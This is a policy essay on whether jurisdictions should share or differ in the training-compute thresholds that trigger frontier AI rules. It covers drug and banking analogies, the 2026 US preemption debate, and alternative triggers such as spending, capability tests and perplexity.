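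In recent years, the United States has often approved drugs first. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* found that, between 2010 and 2019, Europe approved new cancer drugs a median of 241 days after the United States did. The FDA later withdrew three of the drugs and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) withdrew one, which is too few to show whether the European delay was worthwhile. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* found an average delay of only about a month for all types of drugs that both agencies approved between 2013 and 2023, calculated from the year of approval rather than the exact date.

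Regulators that review separately sometimes reach different decisions from the same information. *New drug submissions in Canada* covers seven years in which Canada approved 257 new drugs. Another 15 drugs failed, at least on their first submission, because the regulator rejected them or the company withdrew its application. The FDA approved seven of those 15, including four for which it had the same information as Canada. In two cases, companies withdrew their Canadian applications because of problems Canada had identified, 32 and 71 months before the FDA withdrew the drugs.

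Separate drug reviews are not fully independent. *FDA first to global follow-on* studied cancer drugs that other regulators approved after the FDA had used a faster process. In 19 of the 28 European approvals, the EMA relied on the same main trials but differed from the FDA in at least one part of its analysis. A second agency may notice an error in the first's reasoning, but a flaw in the trials could mislead both.

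Different compute thresholds would probably cause less delay than separate drug approvals, because current AI laws do not require a regulator's permission before each release. Delay could become a serious problem if countries added that requirement. Boeing's case illustrates the trade-off between closer scrutiny and faster approval. After the crashes, Ky said that EASA would examine safety-critical systems on American aircraft more closely and warned that certification would take longer, according to Travel Weekly.

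The table shows how well each part of the banking lesson fits AI thresholds.

| Part of the banking lesson | Does it apply to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A common rule can misjudge the same risk in many places | Yes | Regulators with the same threshold leave out the same models, much as the common aviation rule left out the 737 MAX sensor |
| A different rule or a separate review can expose the mistake | Partly | Brazil and Kelsey noticed problems that others missed, but mainly protected people in their own countries |
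| A wrong number leaves firms unable to absorb losses | No | A compute threshold does not set a financial reserve |
| Firms can harm one another by all reacting to the same limit | No known equivalent | Training below a threshold does not force other developers to react |
| Firms favour whatever the rule treats as safe | Evidence lacking | Developers have a reason to stay below a threshold, but no documented case shows that one did |
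| Firms understate their risks when it benefits them | Evidence lacking | Regulators depend on developers' own compute totals, but there is no known case of a deliberately false one |

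## Should jurisdictions share one threshold or differ?

Jurisdictions can share a method for counting operations, a threshold, a reporting form, or the power to decide. Most arguments for a common threshold are stronger as arguments for common counting and reporting. When jurisdictions differ, most of the arguments for doing so better support using different kinds of trigger than setting different compute thresholds.

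### What a common threshold would save

A company that offers one model in many jurisdictions has to learn the rules in each. Fritz and Giardini, who run a Swiss project that tracks digital policy, compared 11 AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph. They sorted the contents into 70 kinds of requirement and found that governments with the same aims often impose different requirements, and that the details differ even when the requirement is the same. Fritz and Giardini warn that some companies will leave markets rather than comply, and that small firms suffer most because they have fewer resources for compliance.

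Figures for these costs are scarce, and the best-known ones do not concern compute thresholds. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4% of its value. That estimate covers one set of rules for products such as hiring software, not the added cost of rules that differ between jurisdictions. In 2022, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, estimated that separate privacy laws in all 50 US states could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. But privacy laws affect far more businesses than compute thresholds, which apply to a small group of very large developers.

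A second threshold adds almost nothing to a developer's costs, because the developer calculates one total for each model and compares it with both 10^25 and 10^26. Costs rise when laws differ on which operations count, and rise further when they impose different duties. Fritz and Giardini give the example of incident reports. A company may have to send several notices about a single incident, with different deadlines and contents, while it is still trying to limit the damage. A common form would save most of that work even if the thresholds stayed different.

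Common rules also give developers less reason to move to a lenient jurisdiction, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that competition over AI forces governments to weigh the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. He expects countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, although their rivalry will make this difficult.

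Developers usually can't avoid a market's rules by moving if they still want to sell their models there. The EU AI Act covers models on the European market wherever they were trained, so a developer in Texas can escape it only by giving up European customers. Fritz and Giardini mention companies that have held products back: Meta delayed its AI tools in Europe, Apple kept its AI features out, and OpenAI left China. These cases are weak evidence against differing rules. Apple's reason was European antitrust law, and OpenAI probably left as much because of relations between the US and China as because of any AI regulation. And if every country had adopted the rule a company disliked, it might have held its product back everywhere.

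Regulatory arbitrage is a more serious problem for models that developers use only internally. One of the OpenAI models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, and the AI Act may not have covered it. A developer could use such models wherever the rules on internal use are weakest. A common threshold would reduce the incentive to move, but only if the places a developer might move to also adopted it.

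Regulators who oversee the same models can also compare reports and share the cost of testing. Few governments can afford a team that can check whether a frontier model would help someone build a weapon. Different thresholds on the same scale already allow most of this cooperation, since any model above 10^26 operations is also above 10^25. California and the European Commission could compare what they know about every model that California covers, but California would have nothing to share about models that only the Commission covers.

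Mutual recognition, in which one regulator accepts another's assessment instead of repeating it, requires closer agreement on thresholds. A regulator with a threshold of 10^25 cannot rely on one with a threshold of 10^26 to assess models that fall between the two. Recognition saves money because the second regulator does not do its own assessment, but this is dangerous because it can then miss the first regulator's mistakes, as European reliance on the American certification of the 737 MAX showed.

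A compute threshold gives negotiators something definite to agree on. It is easier to check than a treaty duty to oversee "dangerous" models, which each country could define for itself. But agreement has drawbacks, as Cihon, Maas and Kemp warn in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They used the history of other international regimes to compare a single central body with many overlapping ones. A central body has more political power, avoids duplicated work, and stops governments and companies from choosing whichever forum suits them best. However, it is slow to set up and hard to change, and it has to choose between strict duties that few countries accept and weak duties that many do.

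Cihon, Maas and Kemp think a well-designed central body could be valuable, but that being stuck with a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They reach no general verdict on centralisation. They write about institutions rather than thresholds, but a common threshold could also leave governments stuck, because a treaty among dozens of countries would be harder to amend than one government's decree. The Basel Committee agreed on its output floor in 2017, and European banks will not face the full requirement until 2030.

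### Ostrom and the case for many authorities

The political economist Elinor Ostrom gave the best-known defence of polycentric governance, in which many authorities make their own rules. In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999), she argues that when a single authority makes the rules for all the fisheries or forests in a region, each new policy is an experiment on all of them at once, so one false assumption can do damage everywhere. Under polycentric governance, a bad rule does less damage and other authorities can learn from it. Ostrom compares the authorities to engineering teams working separately on the same design problem, where one team may avoid another's mistake.

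Some of Ostrom's evidence came from a study of policing that she and her colleagues carried out in and around Indianapolis in the 1970s. Neighbourhoods with their own small police forces generally received better service than similar neighbourhoods that relied on the city's large force. However, large organisations were better suited to some tasks, such as running crime laboratories, so her polycentric systems include large bodies as well as small ones. Similarly, many AI regulators could share a testing centre while each decides which models to examine.

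The comparison with engineering teams only partly fits AI regulators, because regulators' errors are not independent. A dangerous model that one regulator misses can also harm people anywhere, whereas a poor police force mainly harms the town that pays for it.

Ostrom also valued rules that suit local conditions. Local conditions matter little for the gravest risks, since a model that helps someone build a biological weapon is about as dangerous to South Korea as to California. But jurisdictions also regulate AI to prevent different harms. CSIS finds that the American state laws concentrate on mass casualties and losses above $1 billion, while the European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. A model with many users could manipulate people on a large scale without being especially powerful, so a legislature that worries about manipulation has a good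 reason to choose a lower threshold or to count users instead.

Jurisdictions' priorities differ well beyond frontier models. In Fritz and Giardini's comparison, over 30% of the requirements in China's rules concern fairness, compared with 15% in the EU's. More than 40% of the EU's requirements concern accountability. Fritz and Giardini consider a universal AI rulebook neither realistic nor desirable, and favour interoperability, which means building connections between rules that remain different. Singapore and the United States did this by publishing a guide that matches the parts of Singapore's AI testing framework with those of the American AI risk management framework.

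In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), Ostrom lists the ways dispersed authority can fail: harmful activity moves to places with weaker rules, policies conflict, certification is unreliable, people game the system, and some governments leave the work to others. The last is the most relevant to compute thresholds, because many legislatures have adopted a number that none of them tested.

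### Romano's procedure for approving departures

In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), Roberta Romano seeks a way to keep the Basel accords while letting countries' rules differ. She argues that finance changes too quickly for regulators to know in advance which capital rules will prevent a crisis. In her view, the accords encouraged banks around the world to follow similar strategies, so an error in the rules contributed to a global crisis. The evidence only partly supports this claim about banks' strategies, since banks under the same rule held very different amounts of mortgage securities, but her argument about what regulators can know does not depend on it.

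Romano's procedure works as follows:

1. A national regulator that wants to depart from the accords proposes its own rule.
2. Other countries' regulators review the proposal.
3. If the departure goes ahead, they monitor its effects.
4. If they find that it increases risk to the global financial system, they disallow it.

The common rule remains the default, and each departure from it is an experiment everyone can learn from. The accords could then improve as evidence comes in, before another crisis occurs.

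Review of compute thresholds matters mainly when a jurisdiction wants a weaker rule. If California lowered its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, it would impose costs on developers, but no dangerous model would go unregulated as a result. If the European Union raised its threshold to 10^26, it would drop models that no other compute threshold covers. Replacing compute with a different measure would be harder to judge, because the new rule would add some models to those the common rule covers but leave out others. A jurisdiction could avoid this difficulty by adding the new measure and keeping the compute threshold.

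One weakness of the procedure is that the regulators who chose the common rule also review it, so they may be slow to see its faults. Jurisdictions may also choose not to differ even when they are allowed to. The Basel accords set minimum standards, so any country could already set stricter rules for its banks, but European governments kept the zero risk weight on one another's bonds.

A few countries did use the freedom. The United States and Canada had their own limits on bank leverage long before Basel III introduced an international one. Canadian banks came through the crisis of 2007 to 2009 much better than American banks, so a leverage limit was clearly not enough by itself. But when the Basel Committee decided to add such a limit, it could look at how one had worked in two countries.

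### Are states really laboratories?

In 1932, US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. CSIS applies this idea to AI and urges Congress to treat state laws as useful experiments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, similarly describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy, including federal policy.

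Susan Rose-Ackerman, a scholar of law and economics, questioned the premise in *Risk Taking and Reelection: Does Federalism Promote Innovation?* (1980). A state that tries something new pays for the attempt and takes the blame if it fails, while other states can wait and copy it for free if it succeeds. Politicians seeking re-election therefore often prefer that another state go first. *Laboratories of Democracy?* (Galle and Leahy, 2009) develops the argument and concludes that states will tend to innovate too little.

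Suppose that designing and testing a new trigger for AI models would cost a state $5 million, and that the results would be worth $1 million to each of 20 states. The results would be worth $20 million in total, but any state that paid for the experiment alone would lose $4 million, so each state would wait for another to start and none would.

The history of the 10^26 threshold fits this prediction. New York's legislature dropped its rule on distilled models, California's removed the power to revise the threshold, and no state has published a test of alternatives. But free-riding may not be the reason, because legislators also wanted to reduce opposition from companies. The theory explains developers' duties even less well, because some states did act first. California enacted a frontier law even though other states could have copied any benefits. Illinois then required independent audits,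 which both California and New York had considered and removed.

The states' experiments with audits have also informed federal policy only loosely, giving Congress an idea for a law but not yet any results. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan included independent auditors in their federal draft, the Great American AI Act. Virginia's law only orders a study of such a system, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, although CSIS says the draft adopted a model "recently enacted in Virginia and Connecticut". The audits in Illinois do not start until 2028.

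The effects of state AI rules will be hard to measure by comparing states, because AI companies operate in all of them. If Illinois requires an audit of OpenAI and the company improves its security as a result, users in California benefit too. A later comparison might find no difference between the two states even if the audit worked well. States can still learn from the audit reports, and from whether New York's 72-hour deadline produces better incident reports than California's 15-day deadline. But they cannot learn which models a lower compute threshold would catch while all of them use 10^26.

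None of this justifies a uniform rule, because if states innovate too little, a law that forbids them to innovate would make the problem worse. Economists' usual remedy for free-riding is to subsidize the activity that benefits everyone, so the federal government could fund states to test a new trigger and publish the results.

### How much depends on the number being the same?

Setting different thresholds does little good if every regulator measures the same thing, because they all miss any model below the lowest threshold. If they all adopted the lowest threshold, the number of models that every regulator misses would stay the same, and some regulators would miss fewer. If they all adopted the highest, that number would rise. When regulators use the same measure, the level of the lowest threshold therefore matters more than whether the thresholds match.

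Regulators who choose different measures may still rely on the same few experts. CSIS found that many of the same researchers, campaigners and companies had shaped the European and American rules. A handful of developers hold much of the knowledge needed to design a better trigger, and every regulator has to ask them for it, so adding regulators does not add sources of information.

Jurisdictions that consult the same experts can still make different rules. Europe and the American states heard from many of the same people but chose different thresholds, lists of harms and powers to cover smaller models. Local politics and institutions evidently gave them some independence. They differed least on the choice of training compute as the measure, where a difference would have been most useful.

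Supporters of harmonisation can reply that a common threshold does little harm if it is low and regulators revise it often. They are right about joint misses, but a threshold that tracks a fixed level of ability eventually covers the developers it was meant to spare. By Clark's estimate, adjusted for cheaper chips, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $2.3 million in December 2026. If regulators halved the threshold every eight months to keep pace with better algorithms, it would fall to 1.25 × 10^24 by December 2028, when a run of that size would cost about $130,000. Many universities and small firms could afford one, so regulators would have to make the duties lighter as they lowered the threshold.

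No jurisdiction has yet lowered a training-compute threshold, although the European Commission could lower the EU's without new legislation.

### The American dispute over preemption

Since 2025, Americans have debated uniform versus varied AI rules mostly as a question of preemption, meaning whether federal law should override state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a second attempt, attached to a defence bill, also failed. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS reports that the order also outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" laws, and that the White House asked Congress for preemption in March 2026.

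Obernolte and Trahan's June draft proposed a narrower, three-year ban on states passing, keeping or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that general laws and laws on the use of AI would still be allowed, but that it is hard to separate these from laws on development. A law about chatbots, for example, might require a company to change how it trains them. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois were among the clearest targets. Supporters described them as "federalized" because the draft contained similar duties and the same compute threshold.

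Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* lists opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour groups. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

If the compute needed for a given ability falls three- to tenfold a year, the range that best fits the evidence, it would fall by a factor of 27 to 1,000 over the three-year bar. A model that took 10^26 operations to train at the start would take between 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 by the end. No state could have lowered its threshold in response during those three years. The draft did require annual federal recommendations on whether to update the definitions, but only from 2028.

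In July, the two sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte's office presented it as a uniform national standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". The bill limited preemption to the catastrophic-risk matters it covered, and left states free to legislate on subjects such as child safety and privacy. Capitol Releases reports that this persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, to endorse the bill. In another of its releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, also welcomed the narrower preemption.

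According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, states still could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The summary names the three state laws as the kind of law the clause targets, and it mentions no expiry date.

The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also have let a new Under Secretary of Commerce "increase" the federal compute threshold but not lower it, with a review at least every two years. The official would have had to take into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower a threshold. With states barred from acting, only Congress could have brought smaller models under these rules.

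Advocacy groups objected to the loss of state powers. In July, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed parts of the bill but criticised it for preempting state safeguards. In September, a coalition wrote to the Senate asking for binding federal standards and "a strong floor" that states could add to (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Public Knowledge, which had endorsed the July bill, signed the letter.

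Anthropic supported preemption in its own draft bill, which Politico published in October after a leak. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would have displaced the same state laws and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Purser objected that if Congress preempts state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can "evolve in time". After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the preemption language "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

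The states have mostly responded by legislating. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 a month after the June draft proposed to preempt it, and California's November report recommended stronger rules. By then, support in Washington had also moved away from preemption. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

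In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious frontier bills in early December: Trahan's, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. None is law, and none would preempt stronger state laws. Obernolte, who argued for uniformity in July, is not formally a sponsor of the new FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

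| Proposal | What states could do about catastrophic risk from frontier developers | Who could make the rules cover models trained with less compute |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Nothing that specifically regulates model development, for three years | Congress; states once the bar expired |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Impose no new duties on transparency, audits or incident reports | Congress |
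| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Much the same, with no power to suspend a model | Congress |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act, late 2026 | Keep or pass stronger laws | Congress or any state |

The July bill may have left states more room than the table suggests. States could still have regulated smaller models if courts took "frontier AI" to mean only models above the federal threshold, but not if courts took it to mean the whole subject of catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

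### Why a floor and a ceiling differ

A federal floor sets the minimum protection in every state and lets states add to it, while a federal ceiling prevents them from adding anything. "Floor" and "ceiling" refer to how strict the rules are, so a state that wanted a stricter rule than a federal floor of 10^26 operations would set a lower threshold.

Suppose again that a threshold of 10^26 misses 40% of dangerous models and one of 10^25 misses 20%. Under a ceiling at 10^26, every American regulator misses the same 40%. A floor at 10^26 would let a single state choose 10^25, which would reduce the share that all regulators miss to 20%. Another state might add a trigger based on tests of dangerous abilities. Even if that trigger missed half of all dangerous models, the share that all regulators miss would fall to 10%, provided that its errors were independent of the compute threshold's. A ceiling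 would rule out both the lower threshold and the test-based trigger.

These gains depend on at least one state using its freedom to differ. All three state laws have the same threshold, so a federal ceiling at 10^26 would not immediately increase the number of models that American regulators miss, but it would prevent states from reducing that number later, which matters more each year as algorithms improve. European regulators would still cover models between 10^25 and 10^26, but Americans would benefit only if a developer changed its model for everyone or the Commission shared its findings.

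The best argument for a ceiling is that it limits false alarms. A developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each state, so under a floor the strictest state can effectively set the rule for the whole country. Each additional trigger also covers some harmless models. If five states each added a trigger that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models, with independent errors, together they would flag 41% of them. Voters elsewhere would have had no say in those rules. This may be tolerable for light duties such as publishing a report, but it would be much harder to justify if each state could delay a release, as in a licensing system.

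A uniform federal law can also correct an error in every state at once. The July bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. Congress could therefore have closed much of the gap that the three states share, and a breach like the one at Hugging Face would probably have required a report if the models were above the threshold. But a federal floor with the same definition would have had the same effect without forbidding stronger state rules.

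Under the July bill, state attorneys general could still choose to receive developers' incident reports, and could sue developers who broke the federal rules. A state official might therefore notice something in a report that federal officials had overlooked. But nobody would have to report on a model below the federal threshold, so the states could not catch models that the threshold missed.

Even a federal floor may discourage states from setting different thresholds. The yearly advice from California's Department of Technology must follow federal definitions where possible, so if Congress set a floor at 10^26, the department would probably have to recommend keeping California's threshold there too. The legislature could ignore the advice, but it would need its own reasons for choosing a lower number.

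## Which rules would keep a shared measure without shared misses?

Legislatures could keep training compute as a common measure and still reduce the number of models they all miss. They could lower the threshold or revise it more often. They could also add a trigger based on something other than compute, much as the Basel Committee added the leverage ratio to its risk weights. A second trigger is more likely to catch models trained with little compute, but it is harder to define and run.

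### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that American rules should cover a company if it develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train and it either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

If California, New York, Illinois and South Korea lowered their thresholds to 10^25, they would cover models that only the European Union now covers automatically. The change would not affect models below 10^25, and if efficiency improves at the rates that best fit the evidence, those gains would undo the change within 12 to 25 months.

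David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes a threshold of 10^25 operations. In October he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill, which uses that threshold, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold. He argued that rich companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so the rules would favour companies like Anthropic.

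The comparison with 10^27 operations looks weaker now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 to train. The largest models may be as big as Sacks says, but some frontier models are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold.

The June proposal already addresses the concern about start-ups. Many small companies could afford a training run of 10^25 operations, which now costs only about $2.3 million in chips, but they would have no duties unless they also met the revenue or spending condition. Sacks's word "eventually" is still partly justified, because the dollar thresholds for revenue and spending would rise only with inflation. More companies would pass them as the industry grows, including some far behind the frontier.

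The condition that protects start-ups also exempts any dangerous models they build, because a law that requires two conditions misses models that meet only one. California's SB 53 suggests a compromise. Its lighter duties apply to every developer above the compute threshold, and only its heavier duties depend on revenue. With a threshold of 10^25, that structure would cover more models than Anthropic's proposal and place only light duties on small companies.

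### Keeping the number up to date

The European Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, which the AI Act lets it adopt without a new law. The Commission drafts the change and consults national experts. The European Parliament and the Council of member states then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. The Commission can use the same procedure to add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could introduce a trigger that doesn't depend on compute.

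American states have no equivalent, since California removed such a power from SB 53 before passing it. Their agencies can only advise the legislature. Anthropic suggests that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and that any rulemaking power include safeguards against overbroad use.

At current rates of progress, a threshold revised once a year would be too high by a factor of three to ten by the end of each year. If regulators revised it every three months, it would be too high by at most a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

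Legislatures could avoid repeated decisions by writing a halving time for the threshold into the law, but they would have to choose one, and published estimates differ widely. If every jurisdiction adopted a halving time of 8 months when the true figure was 3.6 months, the threshold would be about 45 times too high everywhere after three years. This shared error would still grow more slowly than the error from a fixed threshold.

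Kumar and Manning considered setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Updating it would never need a vote, and small developers could predict it. But the threshold would rise as the leading developers used more compute, so it could miss models with dangerous abilities that a fixed threshold would still catch.

Suppose the largest run takes 5 × 10^26 operations and produces a model that can help build a biological weapon. The threshold is then 5 × 10^25. If the largest runs grow fivefold in the next year, the threshold rises to 2.5 × 10^26. Meanwhile, the compute needed for that ability falls to between 5 × 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^26, so a smaller developer could build an equally dangerous model that the law no longer covers. A fixed threshold of 5 × 10^25 would still cover that model at the slower rates of progress.

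A relative threshold also depends on how much compute the largest training run used, which developers rarely publish. If several countries tied their rules to the same run, one company's mistaken or misleading figure would shift the threshold in all of them.

### Designating a model below the threshold

Articles 51, 52 and 90 of the EU AI Act, together with Annex XIII, set out how the Commission can designate a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 operations:

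1. The Commission starts on its own initiative, or after its panel of independent scientists sends a reasoned alert about a model.
2. It assesses the model against the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, test results, the model's autonomy and its access to tools.
3. It also considers the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.
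4. If the Commission finds that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, it designates the model, and the developer takes on the same duties as for a model above the threshold.
5. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons.

Designation can catch small models that are unusually capable or very widely used. It could also help regulators elsewhere, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models under its strictest rules. An official in California could use that list to learn about a model that SB 53 doesn't cover.

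Officials first have to find the model, because developers must notify the Commission when training compute crosses 10^25 operations, but not when they train a surprisingly capable model with less. Developers of smaller general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that the Commission can request. However, the Act exempts most models with openly published weights from this duty, and nobody can recall those models after release.

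The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold so far. That could mean no such model deserved it, or that the Commission's staff were busy with models above the threshold. The power to designate such models also burdens developers even when the Commission doesn't use it, because they can't tell from training compute alone whether the strictest rules will apply to them.

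### Covering developers instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law identify large AI developers and regulate their activities as a whole. Its sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

They argue that a model is the wrong unit to regulate. OpenAI's o1-mini was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A system that runs hundreds of small models in parallel might be more dangerous than a single large one. Some dangers, such as a company's failure to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, don't come from a model's properties. A rule based on spending would cover all of these cases at a large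 company without anyone counting operations.

Counting operations is also getting harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a covered model produces a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold. States could answer such questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not in another, even if both use the same numerical threshold. That would slightly reduce shared misses, but only by accident, and it would place some burden on developers.

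An obvious way to evade the rule would be to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few developers are near the frontier that such a split would be easy to spot. This is a good answer for the largest companies.

If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a $1 billion spending trigger would miss the small developers that build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this, and suggest investing heavily in society's defences. A spending trigger would fix the problem that Anthropic's disclosure revealed, in which a large company's best models fall below the compute threshold, but if every country adopted it, regulators would all miss the same small developers.

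Anthropic's proposal is closer to this approach than it looks. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research has almost certainly trained a model above 10^25 operations, so the spending condition mostly decides which companies are covered. Anthropic would also require a risk report every six months on all the models a covered company offers to outsiders, whatever their size, and on any much riskier ones it uses internally.

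A proposed California initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, treats training compute as one of several signs of a company's size, along with valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue and number of employees. It lets a commission adjust the compute figure. But it separately requires that the company control AI systems with frontier capabilities, which could exclude a company behind the frontier.

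California's official recommendations of November 2026 have the broadest scope. According to the Governor of California, the state should set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow" and require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. This would undo a concession from 2025, when foundation models below the compute threshold were excluded from SB 53. A California Assembly analysis lists that exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns.

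If "all AI companies" is meant literally, the standards would cover the start-ups that every other proposal leaves out. They would also cover thousands of companies whose models pose no serious danger, so Sacks's objection would be much stronger here than against the 10^25 threshold. The state could limit the burden on small companies by making their standards very light, for example by requiring a short standard test. Testers could come through two laws the state has already passed. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

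A bill that followed in December is much narrower. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker introduced it to limit the share of computing power that leading AI companies use to develop more powerful AI with AI. The bill targets the five fastest-moving companies, and a state office would adjust the limits every quarter. A ranking of companies can't go out of date the way a compute threshold can, but it always leaves out the sixth company, however dangerous its models are.

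### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability trigger applies when a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Unlike a compute threshold, it doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient. Both leading American developers have endorsed the idea in general terms. Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense over time, as dangerous models take less compute to train. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes regular independent assessments for developers "above specified capability thresholds", and government evaluation of the most capable models before release.

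Neither company specifies the thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's document for this, pointing out that it describes the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods the system would depend on.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a law covering only developers whose models had shown dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. Dangerous abilities also tend to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, so a rule triggered by test results might take effect too late to protect an unfinished model from theft. Mandatory testing by outsiders would remove much of the incentive not to look, but regulators would need another rule to decide whose models to test. Training compute is the usual choice, which brings back the risk that regulators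 miss the same models.

A late-2026 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic concerned a measure between compute and ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. If L is the model's average loss for each token, in natural logarithms, then

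perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 2 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures from tests on private computer code that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a perplexity of roughly 2.7. By the time the loss had fallen to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, OpenAI's models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics.

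Perplexity would have one clear advantage over compute as a legal trigger, though Pachocki did not propose it for that purpose. When a developer finds a more efficient way to pre-train a model, the loss falls even if the number of operations doesn't rise, so a perplexity threshold wouldn't erode in the same way as a compute threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at METR who considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Mowshowitz welcomes it as one measure among several.

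In his reply for Anthropic, Kaplan points out that each company measures loss on its own code, so the figures are not comparable. An independent body could solve this by testing every model on the same secret set of texts. It would be harder to fix loss's failure to reflect post-training. The Rupture Brief reports Kaplan's example of GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A loss threshold would treat the two models as equal, while a compute threshold would at least count the extra training that went into o1. A test on computer code would also reveal little about a model's knowledge of biology.

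### Would a shared test have its own blind spot?

If every regulator used the same test of dangerous abilities, they would all miss any ability the test failed to reveal. The test might fail because the tester didn't know the right way to question the model, or because the developer had trained the model on similar questions. The regulators' errors would be as closely correlated as they would be under a shared compute threshold.

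Shared misses could still be much less common with a good test. If the test missed 10% of dangerous models and a compute threshold missed 40%, regulators would do better to share the test. Two separately built tests might together miss only 3%, if failing either one brought a model under the rules.

Separate testers do not help if developers can choose the most lenient one. Anthropic's draft bill would have let evaluators certify themselves, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. In its own June framework, Anthropic had warned against such "evaluator shopping" and suggested that government agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Random assignment would also limit shared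 misses, because different evaluators would examine successive models from the same company.

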